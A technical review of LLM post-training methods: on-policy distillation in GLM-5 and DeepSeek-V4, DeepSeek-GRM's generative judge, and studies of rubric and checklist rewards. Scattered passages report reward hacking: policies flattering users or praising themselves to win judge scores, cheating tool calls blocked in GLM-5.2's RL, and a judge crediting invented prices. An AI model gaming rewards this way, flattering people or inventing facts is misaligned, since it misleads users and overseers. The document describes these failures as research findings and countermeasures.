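$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

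Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token the student generated at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The fraction compares the teacher's probability for $y_t$ with the student's.

Suppose general RL has made the student draw conclusions too early. Halfway through a proof, it writes "Therefore", a token to which it gives a probability of 0.60 and the reasoning teacher gives only 0.15. The advantage is log(0.15/0.60), or −1.39, so the update makes "Therefore" less likely at that point. In another response, the student writes "Wait" and starts checking its work. If its probability for that token is 0.05 and the teacher's is 0.20, the advantage is +1.39 and the update makes "Wait" more likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero and the token adds nothing to the update.

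This also explains why the checkpoint from general RL can be useful as a teacher right after that stage. If the student starts as a copy of it, the two models initially assign the same probabilities to every token, so training on chat prompts has no effect. As training on mathematics prompts moves the student back toward the reasoning teacher, its chat answers may drift, and the general teacher then corrects them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". DeepSeek-V4 also uses several teachers, but to merge separately trained specialists.

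The method takes less compute than ordinary RL. Because the advantage comes from the teacher, one response per prompt is enough, compared with 32 in GLM-5's reasoning RL, and Zhipu could use batches of 1,024. It also doesn't require scoring the responses, which avoids further reward hacking. But any flaw the teacher learned from its reward models is likely to pass to the student, as with Qwen3's smaller models.

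Zhipu says the distillation effectively reduces the loss of earlier skills, but the main text of *GLM-5* gives no scores from before and after it. The introduction says Zhipu used distillation throughout the RL sequence, while the detailed description says it was the final stage. That description also says distillation recovers skills from reasoning RL and general RL, but doesn't mention agentic RL.

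The finished model's results are consistent with the claim. GLM-5 scored 92.7 on AIME 2026, against 92.9 for GLM-4.7, and 96.9 on another mathematics competition, HMMT November 2025, against 93.5. It also did better than GLM-4.7 in all five everyday areas that Zhipu tested, which included translation, multilingual dialogue and 450 instructions drawn from failures that users had reported. In public voting on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, it ranked first among open models for text. GLM-5 is therefore good at both mathematics and conversation, but its new base model and training data may be partly responsible. Scores on one set of benchmarks after each stage, like those Alibaba published for Qwen3-32B, would show how much general RL lowered performance and how much of that loss the distillation recovered.

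### GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu doesn't appear to have published a new account of general RL since the GLM-5 report. The model cards for *GLM-5.1* and *GLM-5.3* both refer readers to that report. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training".

The publicly known changes concern agent tasks. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu applied GLM-5.2's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of environments. The recipe includes "single-rollout asynchronous optimization", whose name suggests that it uses one rollout per prompt instead of GRPO's groups.

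According to second-hand notes on jc-aiwiki, Zhipu also added a safeguard against cheating during RL for GLM-5.2. A rule flags suspicious tool calls, and a model judges whether each one is an attempt to cheat. If it is, the software blocks the call and returns dummy data so that the rollout can continue.

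## DeepSeek-GRM, V3.2 and V4: written judgements as rewards and the merging of stages

DeepSeek limited preference rewards to R1's last 400 steps because longer training on them seemed to lead to reward hacking. In April 2025, researchers from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University proposed another way to score open-ended responses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that writes its own criteria for each request, critiques the responses against them and then scores each one. DeepSeek later used generative reward models to train V3.2 and V4, and for both models it also changed how it organised the stages of RL.

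### Principles, critique and scores

Liu and colleagues call the criteria "principles". In one example, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM first listed four principles: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the subject (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It then wrote a short critique of each of two responses and scored them 8 and 9 out of 10. This ranking agreed with the dataset's label, whereas a scalar reward model preferred the wrong response. The software reads the final scores and doesn't compute a weighted sum, so the scores may not follow the stated percentages.

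The idea came from a small experiment in which GPT-4o wrote principles for each test question and then scored the responses by them. On the harder chat comparisons in Reward Bench, a benchmark for reward models, this hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy (76.1% without principles, 75.9% with them). When the team kept only principles that had led to a correct verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%, and the filtered principles raised the accuracy of Google's weaker Gemma-2-27B from 59.1% to 68.0%. The filter required knowing the correct verdicts, so it wouldn't work on new requests. But the result suggests that good principles help and that models need training to write them reliably.

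### Training the judge in two phases

The first phase, rejective fine-tuning, is a form of SFT. An older DeepSeek chatbot, V2.5, judged each set of responses three times. The team discarded any judgement that failed to give the best response the highest score, and dropped sets as too easy if V2.5 judged them correctly all three times. V2.5 rarely judged some sets correctly, so the team also collected judgements after telling V2.5 which response was best. V2.5 sometimes skipped the analysis in these judgements, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because it already had the answer. The team trained Gemma-2-27B on 186,000 of the collected judgements and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

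The second phase trained the judge with RL on 237,000 examples. For each example, the judge wrote four judgements of the same responses, and GRPO compared them. A judgement earned a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the response labelled best and −1 otherwise, with ties counted as wrong. If there was only one response to judge, the score had to match the label exactly.

This gives judging a verifiable reward, even when the request has no right answer. But the reward depends on the quality of the labels, and the team had to relabel part of one public dataset because its quality was poor. The reward also checks only the verdict, so a judgement that picks the right response for a bad reason gets the full reward, just as a wrong proof with the right final number did in R1's training.

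The team used a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a weaker one, the judge tended to collapse on particular categories, such as ordinary chat or harmlessness.

Another experiment is relevant to Moonshot's claim that Kimi K2's critic improves at subjective judgement by learning from checkable problems. Some of DeepSeek-GRM's training pairs came from mathematics problems with known answers. When Liu and colleagues left these out, accuracy on the harder chat comparisons fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, and by almost 11 points in a 16-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on the easier chat comparisons rose slightly in both models. Learning to spot errors in mathematics therefore seems to help a judge with some conversations, but these comparisons have a labelled winner and may have little in common with judging the tact of a letter.

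### Voting on a score

A scalar reward model gives the same response the same number every time, so asking it again is pointless. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles on each attempt and reach different scores. The team samples $k$ judgements, shuffles the order of the responses before each one to offset position bias, and adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in judgement $j$. Adding scores also makes the scale finer. One judgement gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, so responses often tie, whereas the sum of eight scores can be any whole number from 8 to 80.

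The paper reproduces a vote on two short programs meant to list the numbers in a sequence. Program B is correct, but Program A adds an extra term, which makes some of its numbers too large.

| Judgement | Program A | Program B | Meta reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgement found a mistake in both programs, although B has none. The other two favoured B, which won by seven points.

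The last column comes from a second model, the meta reward model, which scores the judgements. The team trained this scalar model to predict whether a judgement picks the right response. Normally the software keeps the half of the judgements with the highest meta rewards and adds up only those. If it kept the best two here, the totals would be 12 and 19, and B would win by the same margin, because a tie favours neither side.

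The filter matters more when a bad judgement has lopsided scores. Suppose the first judgement had given A 10 and B 2. The totals would then be 22 for A and 21 for B, so one careless judgement would outweigh two sound ones. Removing it would restore B's win, but the meta reward model has to identify it first, and it can make mistakes.

### Results against scalar models

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on the same base model and with compatible data, which makes for a fairer comparison than one between models from different companies. These are the percentages of cases in which each judge picked the best response:

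| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 32 votes | 32 votes, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward Bench (chat, reasoning, safety) | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference (choices by members of the public) | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness (answers that can be checked) | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
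| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

With voting and filtering, DeepSeek-GRM had the highest average of the judges in the paper, ahead of GPT-4o's 71.3. Its lead over the scalar model without voting is less certain, because the paper's tables disagree. One gives the scalar model 81.7 on Reward Bench, but its scores on the benchmark's four parts average 87.1 in another. A second scalar model, which compares responses in pairs, has the reverse discrepancy, so one of the tables has probably swapped the two models. If the four-part breakdown is right, the scalar model's overall average is 70.0, and a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM is no better.

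DeepSeek-GRM's remaining advantage comes largely from safety. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, it was right 76.1% of the time, while the scalar model was right 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance. The scalar model was slightly ahead on the helpfulness pairs, at 83.0% against 80.5%. It also predicted the public's choices better, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 votes and a filter. Averages across benchmarks therefore somewhat overstate the generative judge's value to a developer who wants a reward for helpful everyday answers.

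DeepSeek-GRM trailed most clearly on checkable tasks. On programming problems it picked the correct solution 50.1% of the time, while the scalar model did so 68.8% of the time. The team suggests that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct reasoning, whereas a generative judge has to work through the solution properly. Giving DeepSeek-GRM the known answer raised its average on these tasks from 59.8% to 91.6%. Developers would normally have that answer for checkable tasks, but this method can't help with requests that have no known answer.

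The measured gain from voting depends on the baseline. A single randomly sampled judgement scored 67.9 on average, and 32 votes raised this to 71.0. But a single judgement scored 69.9 when the model always chose the most likely next token, so the practical gain from plain voting is about one point. Filtering adds nearly two more points. A competing design, which writes a critique but takes its score from a separate numerical output, gained only 0.3 points from eight votes because its scores barely varied.

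The RL phase made voting more useful. It barely changed the score from a single random sample (67.8 after SFT, 67.9 after RL), but raised the score with eight votes from 69.3 to 70.6.

DeepSeek-GRM needs much more computing power than a scalar model because it writes out its principles and critique for every judgement. At R1's 32 prompts per step, a run of 1,000 steps with eight votes would need 256,000 written judgements, even if each one covered all the responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this inefficiency hinders large-scale use in RL. They note that eight judgements can run in parallel without much extra delay, but a developer would still have to pay for the hardware.

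On Reward Bench, 32 combined votes from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored about the same as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.5 and 88.4). However, the larger version had learned from only 50,000 judgements and had not gone through RL, so a fully trained one might well have scored higher.

The most important limitation for general-domain RL is that these experiments test the judge on fixed sets of responses. The paper leaves using it in RL pipelines to future work, so its scores don't show whether a policy could exploit the judge over hundreds of updates. In one of the paper's failure cases, a user complained that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices were out of date, and one response listed "updated" prices. DeepSeek-GRM gave that response credit for accurate real-time prices, which the judge had no way to verify. A policy trained on such judgements could learn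 to invent prices.

### V3.2: one stage for reasoning, agents and conversation

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was using a generative reward model in RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a two-part post-training process of specialist distillation and mixed RL.

DeepSeek first trained separate specialists from the same pretrained model. Six covered mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, and the framework also included writing and general question answering. Each specialist went through large-scale RL and then produced training examples for the final model. According to DeepSeek, a model trained on these examples was only marginally worse than the specialists, and later RL closed the gap. The report's description of the method gives no scores for either claim.

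In the second part, DeepSeek trained the combined model on everything at once:

| Task | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Rules that check the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language |
| Agent tasks with a checkable result | The same |
| Search requests from DeepSeek's helpfulness data | A generative reward model with detailed rubrics covering several aspects of quality |
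| Other general requests | A generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt |

V3.2 attaches a rubric to each prompt, which resembles Liu and colleagues' suggestion to write and store principles in advance so that judging is more efficient. DeepSeek has not disclosed who or what wrote the rubrics, how the judge turns them into a score, or whether it combines several judgements by voting.

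Some of the agent tasks turn everyday requests into problems that a program can check. One asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels, restaurants or attractions. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and cheaper hotels bring different conditions. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but a short program can check whether a plan does, though not whether anyone would enjoy the trip. DeepSeek had an agent generate 1,827 environments of this kind, with 4,417 tasks, and kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

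*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives two reasons for merging the RL stages: it balances performance across domains, and it avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when training moves on to new tasks. The second reason applies to small declines like those of Qwen3-32B after reasoning RL, because as long as mathematics problems stay in the training data, getting worse at mathematics lowers the reward.

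V3.2's single RL stage is only a partial break with R1's two-stage recipe. R1's last 400 steps also mixed reasoning and general prompts, and V3.2's specialists had already gone through RL in their own domains before the combined model's single stage. The biggest change is probably the length of exposure. DeepSeek continued V3.2's RL for thousands of steps, so if general prompts were present throughout, the policy had far more time to exploit the judge than R1 did. DeepSeek's decision to train this way suggests that it trusted its new rewards more, but the report has no chart comparing the general reward with an independent measure of quality, like the one that revealed the problem in R1.

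Because V3.2 mixes all the tasks, the scale of their rewards matters here too. Its version of GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. As with Kimi K2's objective, this stops tiny differences between essays from counting as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, but it also means the judge's scale affects how much influence open-ended tasks have.

A merged stage can also treat tasks differently. DeepSeek found that the best strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model varies by domain, and that mathematics sometimes does best with a weak penalty or none.

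The closest thing to a test of the merged stage is V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data. It scored 96.0 on AIME 2025 to V3.2's 93.1, and its Codeforces rating was 2,701 to V3.2's 2,386. Longer reasoning could account for much of the gap, because DeepSeek also relaxed Speciale's length penalty, and Speciale used about 77,000 tokens per Codeforces problem while V3.2 used about 42,000. DeepSeek also added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs, so the scores don't establish whether training on general and agent tasks reduced V3.2's reasoning ability. A better test would train the same model on the same tasks, once in a single stage and once in sequence.

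*DeepSeek-V3.2* offers even less evidence about the judge. Its main results cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, search and tool use. They show that a model trained in one merged stage can be very good at reasoning, but they include no test of writing or advice, so they don't show whether the rubrics improved everyday answers.

### V4: specialists teach a single model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the previous generation's merged stage of mixed RL. DeepSeek now uses RL only to train the specialists, which it then combines without a further reward.

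DeepSeek trained each specialist from the pretrained model, first with SFT on examples from its own domain and then with GRPO using rewards designed for that domain. The domains include mathematics, programming, agent work and instruction following. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the length penalty and the maximum length. More than ten specialists became teachers for one student.

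V3.2 had also learned from specialists, but by imitating responses they had written. V4's student learns from its own responses, as Qwen3's smaller models did. The objective is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. It is zero when they are identical.

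DeepSeek explains that the student learns from whichever specialist is relevant to the task, so the mathematics specialist guides it on mathematics, although the formula, taken literally, has every specialist correct every response. The software sorts training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one specialist as its teacher.

GLM-5's distillation looks only at the token the student actually wrote. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the student, halfway through a proof, gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.60, "Wait" 0.30 and "So" 0.10, while the teacher gives them 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10. The divergence at this point is

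$$0.60\log\frac{0.60}{0.15} + 0.30\log\frac{0.30}{0.75} + 0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.56$$

With the single-token method, the student gets an advantage of −1.39 for writing "Therefore", +0.92 for "Wait" and 0 for "So". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, these average −0.56, so the method is right on average but noisy in any one case. The full comparison gives the exact value every time. DeepSeek says the noise often makes training unstable, though Zhipu evidently managed with the single-token method.

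The full comparison takes a lot of computing resources, because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and some teachers are very large. Instead of storing the teachers' probabilities, DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal state and recalculates them when needed.

Combining specialists this way avoids having to put proofs and essays on a common scale, because the final stage uses no rewards. DeepSeek still has to choose the weights $w_i$, which it bases on each specialist's relative importance. As in GLM-5, the student can inherit flaws that a teacher learned from its rewards.

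DeepSeek says that distillation practically avoids the loss of performance that often occurs with mixed RL. Earlier, *DeepSeek-V3.2* had presented mixed RL as the way to balance domains and prevent forgetting. Both can be true, because a merged stage could be better than a sequence of stages and still worse than distillation. But *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't support the claim about distillation with an experiment in its account of the method, and its main results compare finished models. Testing each specialist beside the student would show how much performance the student lost, and merging the same specialists by mixed RL would show whether distillation was the better choice.

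### The policy as its own judge

In V4, DeepSeek replaces scalar reward models with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. It collects prompts with rubrics, and the policy itself judges the responses. DeepSeek uses RL to train the policy both to write responses and to judge them. Kimi K2's self-critique is similar.

*DeepSeek-V4* does not specify how the judge is rewarded. One possibility is to reward it for agreeing with a labelled preference, as in DeepSeek-GRM. V4's training includes some human annotations, which could supply the labels. Without such an outside standard, training one model as both policy and judge would be risky. If the model came to favour ornate prose in its own answers, it could also start rewarding it as a judge, and nothing would correct either tendency.

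DeepSeek claims that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its judgements, that the resulting scores are highly robust, and that the arrangement needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. All three claims are plausible. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B could grade itself against detailed medical rubrics without becoming a worse grader, and better reasoning ought to help with the programming comparisons on which DeepSeek-GRM did no better than chance. But in the report's description of the judge, DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations it used, how often the judge agreed with people, or how a scalar model would have performed in its place. Liu and colleagues compared their separate judge with a scalar model and found that the scalar model was better at predicting what the public preferred.

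The V4 report measures open-ended writing, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not. In DeepSeek's own comparisons on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% of the time and lost 34.1%. In creative writing, it won 60.0% of comparisons on following instructions and 77.5% on prose quality. DeepSeek reports less favourable results on the most demanding prompts, where it compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5.

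The creative-writing result is encouraging because prose quality has no checkable reward. But the result can't be credited to self-judging alone, since V4 also has a new architecture and new pretraining data, and the specialists' SFT examples may have shaped its style as much as any reward did. DeepSeek attributes V4's lead over Gemini on the everyday tasks mainly to Gemini's tendency to let its own stylistic preferences override the user's explicit requests.

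## Experiments that isolate the effect of rubric rewards

Several smaller studies, unlike the developers' own reports, keep the model and the prompts fixed and vary only the reward. A common weakness is that the same language model sometimes both supplies the reward and grades the test. A policy that has learned that model's preferences will score higher with it than with other graders.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

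Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in two separate runs, one on about 20,000 medical prompts and the other on about 20,000 science prompts. A stronger OpenAI model wrote a rubric for each prompt after reading the question and a reference answer. It was told to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric and averaged 7.5. Each criterion belongs to one of four weighted categories: Essential (1.0) for facts without which the answer is invalid, Important (0.7) for key reasoning, Optional (0.3) for welcome extras, and Pitfall (0.9) for common mistakes. A response earns the Pitfall weight by avoiding the mistake.

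One medical question concerns a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. Here is one criterion of each kind, slightly simplified:

- Essential: recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours.
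- Important: explains that a partial correction avoids complications.
- Optional: mentions that the patient's test results indicate severe acidosis.
- Pitfall: does not recommend the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks.

Explicit aggregation takes the weighted share of criteria met, as in the rubric for Maria's letter. With $c_1$ to $c_4$ as the verdicts on these four criteria, the reward is:

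$$r = \frac{1.0\,c_1 + 0.7\,c_2 + 0.3\,c_3 + 0.9\,c_4}{2.9}$$

A response that says only "give 150", the correct dose, meets the first and last criteria and scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A thorough response that explains the partial correction, notes the severity and warns of the risks, but recommends the wrong dose of 400, meets the other three criteria, and its summed score is also 0.66.

In implicit aggregation, the judge gives a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole list. It could give the terse response a 7 and the one with the wrong dose a 3, though the method doesn't guarantee this. Gunjal and colleagues found that the single rating worked best overall, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

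They compared both versions with three simpler rewards: a plain rating from 1 to 10, a rating against the reference answer, and a list of four generic criteria, such as conciseness, used for every prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every run. The holistic rubric rating beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 7% improvement on a score of 40 would be less than three points. The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, which the team says is because it missed what each question required.

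The plain rating is also a weak opponent, because its judge never saw the reference answer from which the rubrics came. The advantage over a rating against the reference was small. A further experiment helps to separate the two effects. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
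| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first and last rows, and turning that answer into a rubric adds the other 4.2. A rubric written without a reference did about as well as a reference without a rubric. This matters for requests such as condolence letters, which rarely come with an expert's answer.

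Small differences in this table, such as a one-point gap between rubrics written by people and by a model, could easily be chance, because what appears to be the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2 in another comparison. In that second comparison, keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, removing the Pitfall criteria left it at 37.2, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8. Having a range of criteria seems to help, but grading the importance of each one apparently did not.

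GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded HealthBench, so the training and test judges were not independent, although physicians wrote the test's criteria. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and has an answer key, so the 7% gain on it, though small, is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high scores from its judge.

Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge. When the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching from plain ratings to rubrics raised the trained policy's medical score from 22.0 to 26.7. The score rose from 25.3 to 27.9 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and barely changed with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

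### Checklists against scalar reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklist rewards with a scalar reward model, the usual choice for open-ended requests and a baseline missing from the earlier comparisons. It uses 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

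Their checklists consist of yes/no questions. A checklist that a language model writes from the instruction alone may merely repeat it, so the team first had four small Qwen models answer each instruction, with varying success. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read the answers, listed the ways a response could fail, and rated each checklist item's importance from 0 to 100.

The same 72-billion-parameter model scored each response on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the item's score was the average. When an item allowed an exact check, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, a program also scored it 0 or 100, and the item's score was the average of the program's score and the model's average score. The final score was a weighted average of the item scores.

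The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. All the responses were written before training began, so the policy could not discover new ways to get high scores from the judge. The study therefore tests which score ranks responses more usefully, but not which would remain useful over a long run of GRPO.

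The comparison included two scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model obeys detailed instructions. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores below adjust for style and length respectively:

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
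| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The results support the paper's title for detailed instructions. Checklists gave the best score on all three of those tests, while both reward models lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench. On general requests, Skywork scored higher than checklists on both benchmarks, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. A developer who mainly wants more appealing everyday answers could reasonably choose the scalar model based on this table.

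The judge did much worse without the checklist. In one example, the user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a response full of fragments from several languages, but with it, the judge gave them 95.2 and 0. The method for writing the checklists also mattered. On FollowBench, checklists written from the instruction alone led to a score of 72.8, about halfway between the scores with no checklist and with checklists based on failed responses.

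Skywork was a more accurate judge than the checklists on RewardBench. It picked the better response in 89.9% of the harder chat comparisons, against 80.7% for the checklists, and led by over 20 points on safety. Yet training on its choices made the policy worse at following constraints. Accuracy on fixed pairs, which was the main evidence for DeepSeek-GRM, therefore does not reliably predict how training with a judge will affect the policy.

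A program marks IFEval, so that test is independent of the training judge, and the checklist's gain on it was the least impressive. The score rose by 0.1 points under strict marking and by 2.3 under a looser version that tidies the response before checking it. The paper does not name the models that judged the other benchmarks. Scoring the responses for training took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

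### Rubicon: rubrics for writing and empathy

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also applied rubrics to creative writing and emotional support, where a judge has less definite things to look for than in medical questions or detailed instructions. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the smaller models that Alibaba had trained by distillation, and called the result Rubicon. The starting model could already chat and reason, so comparing it with Rubicon shows what rubric RL adds to a finished model.

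The team built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models, or both together. A rubric may cover a type of task or a single prompt. The team trained on only about 5,000 samples from a collection of over 900,000, after discarding prompts on which the model scored very high or very low. They report that relying on a single rubric risked exploitation, and that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

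| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubicon | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | +4.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | +4.5 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging creative writing) | 56.2 | 69.2 | +13.0 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.4 | 79.6 | +6.2 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.6 | 81.7 | −1.9 |
| Collie (constrained writing) | 35.8 | 40.3 | +4.5 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.7 | 60.8 | +6.1 |
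| Average | 65.3 | 70.5 | +5.2 |

More than a third of the total gain comes from Judgemark, which tests how well a model assesses writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points, which is still good for 5,000 samples.

The effect on reasoning was mixed. Rubicon scored 4.2 points higher on AIME 2024, little more than one problem out of 30, and 0.8 points higher on AIME 2025. The paper emphasizes these gains more than the drops of 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench. The programming loss is larger than the 1.5 points that Qwen3-32B lost during General RL. Neither that stage nor Rubicon's training was aimed at mathematics or code.

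Huang and colleagues don't say which models judged the writing benchmarks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested Rubicon independently in *RubricHub*. It scored 72.8 on WritingBench and 66.8 on Creative Writing v3, and the second score was 15 points below the original figure. The two teams' results were about a point apart on IFEval, which is marked by a program, so the gap in writing probably comes from different judges or settings. The gap doesn't refute the improvement over Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the second team did not retest, but it does show that judged writing scores mean little when compared across papers.

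A different doubt comes from one of the paper's showcases, where the rubric rewards a plain narrative style, with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and penalises anything artificial. Asked when it had felt most alive, Rubicon described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps on which "my body was a symphony of ache". The original model had answered that it has no such experiences and offered to help the user reflect on their own. Rubicon's reply is livelier, but it is hardly plain and describes an experience the model never had.

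Huang and colleagues also found that training on one type of rubric can make a model worse at tasks that another type rewards, which they call the seesaw effect. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered Collie by 6.0 points and IFEval by 5.9, while training only on instruction following lowered EQ-Bench3 by 2.2. They therefore trained in two phases, with strict constraints first and creative and social tasks second. They say joint training often reduced overall performance, but the published chart shows only the two specialised runs, so readers can't compare the two-phase schedule with a mixed run.

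Rubicon's reward combines criteria in more ways than a weighted sum. For example, it can give diminishing credit for excellence on a single criterion, to encourage balanced responses. It also allows a veto, in which failing one critical criterion cancels all the other points. The team used a veto against reward hacking. After early training runs, they examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and found that these often praised the user's question or the response itself. In later runs, any response that did either received zero.

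Moonshot also banned flattery and self-praise in Kimi K2's published rubrics. Two teams with different models and judges arrived at the same rules, which suggests that language-model judges reward these habits quite generally. Huang and colleagues say the veto let them train for longer without sudden jumps in reward, but they give no figures comparing runs with and without it.

### Stricter rubrics

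If the rubric is too lenient, all the responses to a prompt can earn full marks, and GRPO then has nothing to work with. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this in RubricHub, a set of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics covering medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. They generated each rubric in three steps:

1. A language model writes criteria with a sample response in front of it, following general principles such as testing one thing at a time.
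2. A model merges the lists that several different models have written, to reduce the blind spots of any one of them.
3. A model studies two of the best responses and adds criteria that separate an excellent response from an exceptional one. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about handling unusual inputs efficiently.

The resulting rubrics are long, with more than 30 criteria on average in writing and medicine, and hard to satisfy. Even the large Qwen3-235B earned only about 60% of the available points.

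The team's most useful experiment kept the questions of Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only their rubrics. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Switching from the old rubrics to the new ones raised its score after RL from 47.7 to 62.1 on HealthBench and from 76.7 to 82.5 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions.

But the new rubrics also came from more recent models, such as GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-4o had written the old medical rubrics. On RubricHub's own medical questions, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step produced a HealthBench score of 60.9. The first step of the procedure raised it to 63.8, merging to 65.0 and the stricter criteria to 66.2. The three-step procedure therefore added about five points, and much of the 14-point improvement over the old rubrics is probably due to a stronger model writing the new ones.

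Li and colleagues also tested penalties for mistakes. Including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which the team attributes to judges being less accurate on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had found that Pitfall criteria made no difference. Neither result supports the idea that a good rubric should list mistakes to avoid, but both teams used machine-written lists, and a human expert might anticipate mistakes better.

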